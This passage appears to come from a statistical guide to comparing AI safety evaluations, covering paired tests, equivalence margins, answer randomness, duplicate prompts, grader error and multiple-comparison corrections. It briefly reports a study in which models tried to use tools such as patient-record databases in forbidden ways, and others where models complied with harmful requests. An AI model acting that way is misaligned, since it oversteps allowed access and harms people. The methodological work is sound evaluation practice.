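Pairing reduces the required number of prompts most when the new model fails only prompts that the old model also fails. For a drop from 1% to 0.5%, the models then disagree on only 0.5% of prompts, always in the new model's favour. The variance of the difference on a single prompt is the share of discordant prompts (those on which the models disagree) minus the squared gap in failure rates, or 0.005 − 0.000025 = 0.004975. Dividing by the squared gap gives 199, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,560 prompts. An exact test needs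 slightly more, about 1,580, because it requires at least six discordant prompts. Pairing therefore reduces the requirement from about 4,670 prompts to about 1,600, roughly a third as many.

If the old model fails only half of the prompts that the new one fails, the comparison takes about 3,130 prompts. If the models fail independently, it takes 4,670 again, because two models with such low failure rates would then almost never fail the same prompt.

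These numbers are still several times the size of the standard refusal tests. On AdvBench, even the best case should produce only 2.6 discordant prompts, meaning prompts where just one of the two models fails. A two-sided exact test needs at least six, and the chance of getting them is about 5%. A one-sided test needs five, which gives it a power of 12%. Both figures are lower than Kaur's 22.6%, which is close to the 24% that the normal approximation gives for separate samples. With so few failures, the exact test is considerably stricter than the approximation.

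Published comparisons suggest that pairing reduces the number of questions needed by less than the best case. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between five open models on four capability tests and found that pairing typically reduced the number by a factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula used as the baseline to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.) Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less.

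On refusal tests too, each side of a comparison tends to refuse some requests that the other does not. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared the refusals of seven models, each with and without access to tools, on three sets of harmful requests that include images. Tools made every model less safe on every set, and all 21 differences were significant. But on one set, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only without tools and 96 only with them. Across the whole study, for every 100 requests that a model refused only without tools, it refused between 35 and 81 others only with them. These models were far from the ceiling, and disagreements may follow a different pattern near it. Still, an evaluator who plans a test on the assumption that the safer model will refuse everything the other refuses is probably too optimistic.

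The number of prompts needed depends on how often the two models disagree, so the smallest difference a test can detect depends on the models being compared as well as on the test. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, gives an example with two changes tested on the same number of questions. A 3-point gain from one change was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from the other, because the first change altered fewer answers.

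Kübler and colleagues conclude that evaluators looking for deterioration should remove prompts on which the models are unlikely to disagree, because these take compute to run but add no evidence. They dropped almost half the questions in a large knowledge test and kept most of the informative ones. For the same reason, harder prompts are better for testing refusal. If the old model fails on 10% of the prompts, about 430 are enough to detect a halving of that rate, even without pairing. The result applies only to those harder prompts, so the developer still needs the full set to estimate the overall failure rate. The evaluator should also select the prompts without looking at which ones the old model failed. Some of those failures will have happened by chance, so a new model tested on them would look better even if it were not.

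### The public evidence for o1

Deliberative alignment trains models to reason about written safety rules before answering. OpenAI's 2024 paper on the method reported that o1 resisted attempts to obtain harmful answers better than other leading models and refused fewer harmless requests. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) tested whether the public benchmarks in that paper were enough to support that claim for the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated the underlying counts by measuring pixels in a published chart.

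| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests resisted | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, with human marking | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The first difference is clearly significant and the second is not, so the public results do not establish an improvement on both measures. The third row comes from a check in OpenAI's appendix, in which people rather than an automated grader marked the answers. It suggests that much of the gap on harmful requests came from how the answers were graded. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's overall findings remain sound because its paper also includes larger internal datasets, but outsiders cannot use those datasets to make their own comparisons.

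One weakness of the reanalysis is that it treats the models as if they had answered separate prompts. On XSTest, o1 failed 18 prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 28. If they had no failures in common, the exact paired p-value would be about 0.18. If Claude also failed all 18 of the prompts that o1 failed, the discordant counts would be 10 and 0, and the p-value would be 0.002. The difference is significant if they shared at least 13 failures, but the published totals don't show how many they shared. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attached images affect refusals, avoids this problem by printing both discordant counts beside each result, which is all a reader needs to recalculate an exact McNemar test.

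### Showing that a model has not become less safe

A developer who replaces a model with a cheaper or faster version usually wants to show that safety has not suffered, and often reports that the new model's score is not significantly different. On a small benchmark, this is very weak evidence. Kaur's figures apply equally to a failure rate that doubles from 0.5% to 1%, so a one-sided test on AdvBench would miss the doubling about 77% of the time. A developer could make a reassuring result even more likely by using fewer prompts.

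An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing important has changed. The evaluator first chooses a margin m, the largest change that would be unimportant in practice. The test assumes that the true change is at least that large, and the evaluator has to reject that assumption using the data. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against an increase of m or more and one against a decrease of m or more. Both tests pass when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. For a claim of no regression, only an increase in the failure rate matters, so only the upper end of the interval has to be below m.

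*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds, the software that lets a model work in several steps or alongside other models, change scores on four safety benchmarks. It used an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, registered in advance. Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the average score by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent, because a difference can be distinguishable from zero and still be too small to matter.

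The number of prompts again depends on disagreement. If d is the share of discordant prompts and the models are in truth equally safe, a test with 80% power for a claim of no regression needs

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies this formula to models compressed to make them cheaper to run. In one example, two compressed versions of the same model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but the first version alone solved 9.1% of the problems and the second alone solved 8.5%. Singh calculates that showing equivalence to within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, which is correct for ruling out a larger difference in one direction. Ruling it out in both directions with the same power takes about 39% more problems, or roughly 3,780, because the observed difference can then be too large in either direction.

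Margins that suit capability tests are far too wide for a saturated safety test. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5, because its stronger and weaker groups of models differ by 30 to 48 points. If a model fails 1% of harmful requests, even a 2-point margin would allow its failure rate to triple. A margin of half a point is more reasonable. If both models fail 1% of prompts and share half of their failures, they disagree on 1% of prompts, and the formula gives about 2,470 prompts for that margin. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the smallest margin that has 80% power is 1.1 points, so the test could rule out only increases that roughly double the failure rate or more.

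When neither model fails any question, the interval for their difference has zero width, like the textbook interval for a perfect score. This happened in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, where seven of eleven runs answered all 98 questions correctly. The evaluator can still apply the bound for zero failures to discordant questions, meaning those that only one of the two models failed. Two models with perfect scores have no discordant questions among the 98, which limits their difference to about 3 points in either direction. That supports equivalence within 5 points but not within 2.

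Singh audited 16 equivalence claims from research papers, model release notes and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance, and none published question-by-question results for the tests it relied on. Identical overall scores are a poor substitute for those results. Among 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found 145 with exactly the same score, and in 128 of those the two models had failed different questions.

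## Repeated answers, related prompts and grading errors

The sample sizes in the last section assume independent prompts, one answer to each, and a grader that makes no mistakes. Safety tests rarely meet all of these conditions.

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At 0 the model always picks the word it rates most likely, and at 1 it samples words according to its own probabilities. A score can change because the evaluator picked different prompts or because the model answered the same prompts differently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first source data noise and the second prediction noise.

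### Data noise and prediction noise

Let q be the probability that a model fails a particular prompt. It varies from prompt to prompt, and its average is the overall failure rate p. The variance of a single pass-or-fail mark then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Var(q) is the data noise, which measures how much the prompts differ in difficulty. E[q(1 − q)] is the prediction noise, the randomness of the answer to a given prompt, averaged over all prompts. If the model answers each of n prompts K times and the score averages all the answers, the standard error is

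standard error = √((Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/K) / n)

More answers per prompt reduce only the prediction noise, while more prompts reduce both. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for three models that all have a 1% failure rate.

| Model | 400 prompts, 1 answer each | 400 prompts, 5 answers each | 2,000 prompts, 1 answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of prompts every time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
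| Fails 2% of prompts half the time | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fails every prompt 1% of the time | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With one answer per prompt, the formula reduces to the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which therefore already includes both kinds of noise. The spread of scores across repeated runs of the same test captures only the prediction noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, for calculating its error bars this way. If a model gave identical answers on every run, these error bars would be zero, even though its score could differ on another set of prompts.

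An evaluator can estimate how much of the total variance is prediction noise by rerunning only the prompts that the model failed, which takes few extra runs. If a share f of those failures recurs and p is the overall failure rate, prediction noise makes up (1 − f)/(1 − p) of the variance, which is almost exactly 1 − f near the ceiling. The estimate is rough when there are only a handful of failures, so each of those prompts needs several reruns.

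### How often refusals change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that start the random draws). A grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. The majority label of three answers matched it 95.1% of the time, and that of ten answers matched it 97.8% of the time.

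Much of the disagreement comes from mixing temperatures. When Larsen compared answers only with others at the same temperature, a single answer matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Having a separate label for partial compliance also adds disagreement. Across the four models, 24.9% of requests received more than one label, but this fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

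The 92.5% figure doesn't mean that a single-answer score is wrong by 7.5 points, because some requests look safer than usual on a given run, others look less safe, and these errors tend to cancel. One answer per prompt therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. Majority voting biases the estimate because it counts a model that complies with a request in two answers out of five as safe, although a user who asks once has a 40% chance of getting help. Larsen's advice to take three or more answers is sound for deciding how a model usually treats a particular request, but to estimate a failure rate, the evaluator should average the answers instead of voting.

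These models were also far from the ceiling, refusing between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time. Llama's instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. In 89% of these, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. The study therefore can't show whether a model near the ceiling would have much less prediction noise, or whether its few remaining failures would be the borderline requests it answers inconsistently.

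Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Llama gave identical text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Larsen attributes the remaining variation mainly to rounding differences when a graphics processor handles many requests at once. Wang points out that lowering the temperature can also change the average score, while averaging repeated answers doesn't. Beyer and colleagues object that most academic safety tests use temperature 0 although chatbots usually don't, so a model that looks robust in the test may still produce harmful answers a significant share of the time in actual use.

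### When to add answers and when to add prompts

Repeated answers are most useful when comparing two models on the same prompts. If the same prompts are difficult for both models, the differences in difficulty largely cancel, and most of the remaining noise is prediction noise. Wang found this pattern in most comparisons across many tests of mathematics and programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needed a gap of 11 points for significance. Pairing the problems and averaging many answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. The main source of noise also depends on temperature. On a test of code reasoning, it was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the pattern may not hold for refusals.

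Suppose that on 2% of prompts, an old model fails half the time and a new model fails a quarter of the time, and that neither fails on the rest. The overall failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. The power formula requires about 3,130 prompts with one answer per prompt, or about 660 with ten. Each model then has to produce about 6,600 answers instead of 3,130, but the extra computing time often costs less than writing the roughly 2,500 additional good prompts.

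If the old model instead always fails the same 1% of prompts and the new one always fails half of those, the comparison needs the 1,560 prompts calculated in the last section, no matter how many times the models answer each prompt.

### Related prompts

Benchmarks often include many prompts built from one template or several rephrasings of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, although refusals can depend on wording. Extra versions therefore provide less information than new requests would.

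Suppose the prompts come in families of m, and the marks of any two prompts in the same family have correlation r. The variance of a family's total is then m·p(1 − p) from the individual marks, plus m(m − 1)·r·p(1 − p) from the pairs. Independent prompts would give only the first part. Dividing the sum by it gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective sample size = n / design effect

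Kaur applies this correction to safety benchmarks. With families of 10 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With families of 25, the design effect is 3.4, and the same 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153. Even a weak correlation matters in a large family because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of prompts.

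The effective sample size is meant for standard errors, and Kaur warns that using it in a binomial formula is only an approximation. For zero failures on the 520 prompts in families of 10, the rule of three with an effective sample size of 274 gives an upper bound of about 1.1%, compared with 0.57% for independent prompts. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families, gives 0.82%, so the approximation overstates how much the correlation raises the bound.

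AdvBench has many near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of its 520 prompts and found that over 45% had a near-duplicate at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at the same 0.85 threshold.

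Suppose 234 AdvBench prompts (45%) formed 117 pairs, and the two prompts in each pair always had the same result. The benchmark would then contain 403 distinct requests, but its average score would be only as precise as one from 359 independent prompts, because each duplicated request counts twice. Larger groups of matching prompts would reduce the equivalent number of independent prompts further.

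The number of duplicates found depends heavily on the similarity measure. Larsen also removed near-duplicates before testing, by comparing character strings with a threshold of 0.9, and kept 491 of the 520 AdvBench prompts. Calculating the design effect requires the correlation between results, which neither measure of wording gives. An evaluator can avoid estimating this correlation by grouping the prompts into families, averaging the marks within each family, and calculating the standard error from the spread of the family averages. This is simplest when the families are the same size.

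### What counts as one trial

Several answers to the same prompt also form a family. Anthropic's Claude 2 card reports failures on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers to each. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the failure rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2% (4 to 20 of 1,640 answers), before allowing for sampling error.

Treating the 1,640 answers as independent would make the result look too precise. Kaur writes that, according to the card, about half of the sampled answers to one of the four prompts were affected, far more than a failure rate near 1% would produce if answers were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the design effect is 3, and the 1,640 answers give about as much precision as 547 independent ones.

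Whether failures are counted per answer or per prompt also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement described the model as "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses on an internal set of harmful prompts. Suppose an old model answers each prompt in some group harmfully half the time, and a new one does so a quarter of the time. The failure rate per answer has halved. But if a prompt counts as failed when any of five answers is harmful, the old model fails 97% of the prompts and the new one 76%, a reduction of only about a fifth.

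### When most flags are false

The grader also makes errors. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the model's true failure rate is 0.5%. Among 10,000 answers, 50 are harmful, and the grader flags 45 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 acceptable answers. The measured failure rate is 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of the flags are false.

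If a developer then halves the true rate to 0.25%, the measured rate falls by only about 15%, to 1.2%, because the false flags remain. Detecting this improvement on separate samples takes about 41,700 prompts per model with this grader, compared with about 9,400 with a perfect one.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the measured rate with estimates of sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have also labelled. Applied to failures, the correction is

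true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this is (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445/0.89, or 0.5%. The confidence interval has to cover the uncertainty from the calibration set as well as from the test. Write p for the true rate, M for the measured rate on n answers, s₁ for the sensitivity estimated on n₁ harmful answers, and s₀ for the specificity estimated on n₀ acceptable ones. The squared standard error of the corrected rate is then approximately

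[M(1 − M)/n + p²·s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + (1 − p)²·s₀(1 − s₀)/n₀] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

Near the ceiling, specificity matters far more than sensitivity because nearly all the answers are acceptable. With 520 test answers and a calibration set of 100 harmful and 500 acceptable answers, an estimated rate of 0.5% has a standard error of 0.77 points. Even with unlimited test answers, the standard error would be 0.50 points. Reducing specificity's contribution to 0.1 points would require people to label about 12,400 acceptable answers.

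### How well graders agree

Graders agree much more on refusals than on harm. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two language models from different developers grade the answers of 21 open models. On over-refusal, the graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two graders' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On a set of hate-speech prompts, one grader gave Llama 3.1 8B a failure rate of 0.11% and the other gave it 1.12%. This gap of about one percentage point is as large as the differences between leading models on a saturated test.

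To find out which grader was more reliable, one of the researchers checked 50 answers that the two graders had labeled differently. The researcher agreed with one grader on 94% of the answers and with the other on 82%. The two figures can't both refer to the original three labels, since a person can agree with at most one of two different labels. They may refer to just two labels, safe and unsafe, in which case the graders must have agreed on whether most of the 50 answers were safe. Either way, the check doesn't show which grader measures harmful compliance correctly.

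High overall agreement can hide disagreement about the rare failures. In Larsen's study, two graders gave the same label to 89.1% of about 35,000 answers, with a kappa of 0.62. Most of these were plain refusals. Of the 2,915 answers that one grader labelled as full compliance, the other gave the same label to only 49%. A grader can also label identical answers differently. When Qwen 2.5 7B produced exactly the same text twice, the grader gave the copies different labels 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Llama. Running the grader at temperature 1 probably contributed.

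Grading errors that differ between models are especially harmful to comparisons. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used graders on more than five million answers and found that they differed by up to 24 points, depending on the model, even though all four models derived from the same original. Suppose two models both fail 0.5% of the time, but the grader's specificity is 99% for one and 98.5% for the other, perhaps because the second model adds warnings that lead the grader to mark more safe answers as unsafe. The measured rates are 1.4% and 1.9%. Correcting both with the first model's calibration would give 0.5% and 1.1%, so the second model would appear to fail about twice as often as the first.

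For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators not to share one calibration set between models by default. It recommends reporting the grader's accuracy for each model with confidence intervals. It also warns that when two models have nearly equal scores, even a modest remaining bias can reverse their ranking or create a false difference.

### Combining human and grader labels

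Prediction-powered inference combines many grader labels with human labels on a small random sample of the same answers. In its basic form, the estimate is the failure rate from the grader's labels on all the answers, plus the average difference between the two sets of labels on the sample (human minus grader). The correction doesn't need separate estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the human labels are right, it removes the grader's bias on average, however poor the grader is.

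Arawjo adapted this method to common significance tests, after finding in simulations that tests on raw grader scores produce too many false positives. High agreement between graders and people did not prevent these errors. For many numerical rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", and for pass-or-fail labels the risk never disappeared. In one demonstration, a test on scores from a grader with "substantial agreement" with people found a highly significant difference where none existed.

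Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, which is far too few when scores are near the ceiling. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 200 answers contains one failure on average. The grader from the earlier example would also help little. Its labels match the truth 99% of the time, but their squared correlation with the truth is only 0.28. Arawjo considers the method worthwhile only at 0.4 or above, and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use.

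With 200 human labels and a very large number of grader labels, the basic estimate would have a standard error of 0.72 points, which is worse than the 0.50 from the human labels alone. Arawjo uses a refined version that gives the grader less weight when it is less informative. With the best possible weight, the standard error would fall to 0.42 points, equivalent to having about 276 human labels instead of 200.

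On a saturated refusal test, having people check every flagged answer is usually more efficient. Beyer and colleagues recommend this manual screening wherever possible. The example grader flags only about eight answers out of 520, and removing the false ones leaves a confirmed failure rate of 0.45%. If the true rate halves, so does the confirmed rate. Dividing the confirmed rate by the grader's sensitivity accounts for the harmful answers it missed. With a sensitivity of 90%, estimated on 100 harmful answers, uncertainty about the sensitivity adds an error of only about 0.02 percentage points. But the 100 answers have to resemble the tested model's own harmful answers, and the reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote each answer they check.

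### Test conditions

Two laboratories can use the same prompts and the same model and still get different scores. Beyer and colleagues repeated one safety test on Llama 3.1 8B with small changes to the set-up that a careful researcher might have chosen. Between 71% and 85% of harmful requests succeeded when the model had a system prompt (standing instructions that it receives before the user's request), compared with 47% when it had none. Formatting the conversation with a popular software library's default chat template instead of Meta's raised the rate from 77% to 85%. Storing the model's numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 lowered it from 77% to 71%.

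Failure rates in this range change more easily than rates near 0% or 100%, so a saturated test should show smaller changes, but these could still be larger than the gaps between the leading models. A rise in the failure rate from 71% to 85% multiplies the odds of failure by 2.3. If a change of set-up multiplied the odds by the same amount for a model that fails 1% of requests, its failure rate would rise to 2.3%.

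Differences in scores between set-ups can be noise. Epoch AI tested one of OpenAI's open models on a 198-question science test, using several prompt formats and temperatures, and found average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when the set-up stayed the same.

Epoch AI found larger problems with the companies that host open models. Some returned errors, empty responses or cut-off answers, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in its comparison. On a refusal test, the same faults could make a model look safer, because a grader that checks for harmful content will find none in an empty response. Evaluators should count errors and cut-off answers separately from refusals.

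Adding prompts or answers doesn't reduce a difference caused by the set-up, because the set-up affects the whole test in the same direction. A developer who compares a new model with an old model's published score may be measuring a change of template. Rerunning both models with the same settings, hosting and grader avoids this, although a template that suits one model may still disadvantage the other.

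## Many comparisons and choosing the best result

Safety reports usually contain more than one comparison. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, for example, cover single harmful requests, longer conversations, harmless requests and election integrity, and some of them compare the model with and without a system prompt. A report that splits its results by 10 harm categories, 5 languages and 2 settings makes 100 comparisons with one older model, or 200 with two. At the 5% significance level, 100 comparisons between equally safe models produce five false findings of a difference on average.

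Statisticians call the chance of at least one false finding in a group of tests the family-wise error rate. If each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false finding, the chance that 20 independent tests produce none is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the family-wise error rate is 64%.

The family-wise error rate is lower when comparisons share models or prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing all six pairs gave a family-wise error rate of 19%, versus 26% for six independent comparisons. The rate falls further when scores are near the ceiling. If two equally safe models disagree on exactly eight prompts, the exact McNemar test is significant only when all eight go the same way, which happens 0.8% of the time. Twenty independent comparisons like this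 have a family-wise error rate of 14.5%.

### Three corrections on one set of results

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor in six harm categories, and five of the six p-values are below 0.05. The table shows the threshold each p-value must meet under three correction methods, and whether the category counts as a finding.

| Category | p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
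|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.004 | 0.0083, yes | 0.0083, yes | 0.0083, yes |
| Malware | 0.009 | 0.0083, no | 0.0100, yes | 0.0167, yes |
| Weapons | 0.026 | 0.0083, no | 0.0125, no | 0.0250, yes |
| Hate | 0.030 | 0.0083, no | 0.0167, no | 0.0333, yes |
| Self-harm | 0.045 | 0.0083, no | 0.0250, no | 0.0417, no |
| Privacy | 0.400 | 0.0083, no | 0.0500, no | 0.0500, no |

Bonferroni's method divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.05/6 = 0.0083 for six tests. The chance of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 6 × 0.0083, or 5%.

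Holm's method tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the limit after each success, from 0.05/6 to 0.05/5 to 0.05/4. The p-value for weapons is above its limit, so the procedure stops there and confirms neither weapons nor any later category. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%. If k categories have no real difference, the procedure reaches the first of them after at most 6 − k successes, when the limit is at most 0.05/k. Bonferroni's argument then covers those k categories. Holm's method confirms everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so it is usually the better choice.

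The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. The limit for the i-th smallest of m p-values is 0.05 × i/m. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. Hate meets its limit, so weapons also counts, even though its p-value of 0.026 is slightly above its own limit of 0.025. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, while Bonferroni and Holm work under any correlation.

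A 5% false discovery rate is an average over repeated analyses, so the false share of any particular list can be higher. If no category has really changed, every finding is false, and the method keeps the rate at 5% by producing findings in only 5% of analyses. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of whether language models have consistent preferences, overstates the guarantee by treating it as a limit on the expected number of false findings in a list of a given length.

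Software often prints adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's adjustment sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies them by 6, 5, 4 and so on, and raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. Weapons gets 0.104, and so do hate and self-harm, although their products are 0.09. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, reports a similar tie. Three pairs of neighbouring models in its ranking of nine all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The paper highlights only eight pairs but corrects for all 36, because unreported comparisons also count.

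Holm suits a release decision when the developer will publicly claim that the new model is safer in particular categories, since any one false claim would mislead users. Researchers who are choosing categories to investigate further can tolerate a few false leads, so they can use Benjamini-Hochberg. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses it for this purpose, noting that 60 uncorrected tests would produce about three false findings by chance.

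Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusions on real data. When Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and 3 did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. A different but equally reasonable analysis gave one of those three a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033.

### A correction planned in advance

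Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models harmful requests along with tools, such as a database of patient records, and recorded whether each model tried to use a tool in a forbidden way. The system prompt was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. They planned to compare each pair of prompts for each model, which made 18 comparisons, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. All 18 differences were significant before correction and 16 after it. The other two were between the neutral and tool-encouraging prompts, with p-values of 0.007 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.017 for Kimi K2.5. They did not correct their unplanned analyses, which they labelled exploratory.

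A correction for multiple comparisons works as intended only if the results don't influence which comparisons it covers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) corrects for eight comparisons but acknowledges that the researchers chose those eight after the results were available. The correction doesn't account for the other comparisons they could have chosen. Recording the list in advance lets outsiders check that the results didn't influence it.

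For groups of about 252 interactions, Cartagena and Teixeira calculate a minimum detectable difference of 10 to 13 points at 80% power and the 5% significance threshold. The stricter threshold of 0.0028 raises the required gap from 2.80 to 3.83 standard errors, so the minimum detectable difference becomes 14 to 18 points. The main results list about 756 interactions per group, which would lower that minimum to 8 to 10 points if repeated runs of the same scenario were independent.

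The study also found that blocking forbidden tool calls had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them. Attempt rates differed by up to 4.5 points, however, and Cartagena and Teixeira warn that they can't rule out a small effect. On a refusal test where models fail 1% of the time, a rise of 4.5 points would be a serious regression.

### When a missed regression costs more than a false alarm

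Strict correction makes real regressions harder to detect. With 20 comparisons, Bonferroni's limit of 0.0025 raises the minimum number of discordant prompts needed for a significant result from six to ten. On a 400-prompt test, the measured failure rate would have to rise by at least 2.5 percentage points to reach significance.

Suppose a developer compares two models in 20 harm categories, testing each model on a separate sample of 1,000 prompts per category. The true failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4% in one category and hasn't changed in the other 19. The table gives approximate results for one-sided tests for regressions.

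| Threshold | Chance of detecting the regression | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (Bonferroni) | 43% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 84% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 96% | 3.8 |
| 20%, then 5% on new prompts | 81% | 0.19 |

If missing the regression is more than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, the 5% threshold has a lower expected loss than Bonferroni. If it is more than about 23 times as bad, the 20% threshold is better still. These ratios assume that one category has certainly become worse. If the chance of that is only 10%, they are about ten times as large.

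Strict correction reduces false alarms, which delay releases and take up reviewers' time. Developers may retrain a model to fix a problem that doesn't exist, and a team that gets a false alarm with almost every release may start ignoring alarms. But strict correction also makes real regressions easier to miss, and a missed regression reaches users, while a false alarm may require only a retest. Correction also creates a bad incentive, because developers can make regressions harder to detect by adding comparisons in which nothing is likely to change. Adding 80 of these to an original 20 cuts the Bonferroni limit for each comparison to a fifth of its previous value. Arawjo corrects for multiple comparisons by default but also warns against overly conservative methods.

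The better policy depends largely on what happens after an alarm. A strict threshold makes sense if every alarm blocks a release, but it can be lenient if an alarm only leads to another test. Developers can therefore use Holm for claims of improvement and a lenient one-sided threshold for regressions. In the example, retesting every flagged category on new prompts detects the regression almost as often as a single test at 5%, with a fifth of the false alarms. This requires retesting about five categories on average. For the most severe harms, a developer could reasonably delay the release at the first alarm.

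A claim that no category has become less safe needs no correction for multiple comparisons if every category must pass its own no-regression test. We would make the claim wrongly only if a category that became less safe passed its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, however many categories there are. But if each of 20 independent tests has 80% power, an unchanged model will pass all of them only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires 98.9% power in each category, which takes about 2.5 times as many prompts.

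### The best of 20 checkpoints

Developers save many checkpoints (versions of a model) during training and may release the one with the best safety score. This biases the reported score upward even if they compare no other models. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 97% on a 400-prompt test. Each score has a standard error of 0.85 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average about 97 + 1.87 × 0.85 = 98.6%. An exact binomial calculation gives 98.5%, or about 6 failures instead of the expected 12, so the chosen checkpoint appears to have about half its true failure rate.

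The bias is smaller when checkpoints fail the same prompts. If their scores have correlation r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), because an easy set of prompts raises all the scores together. The best checkpoint would appear to score about 98.1% at a correlation of 0.5 and 97.5% at 0.9.

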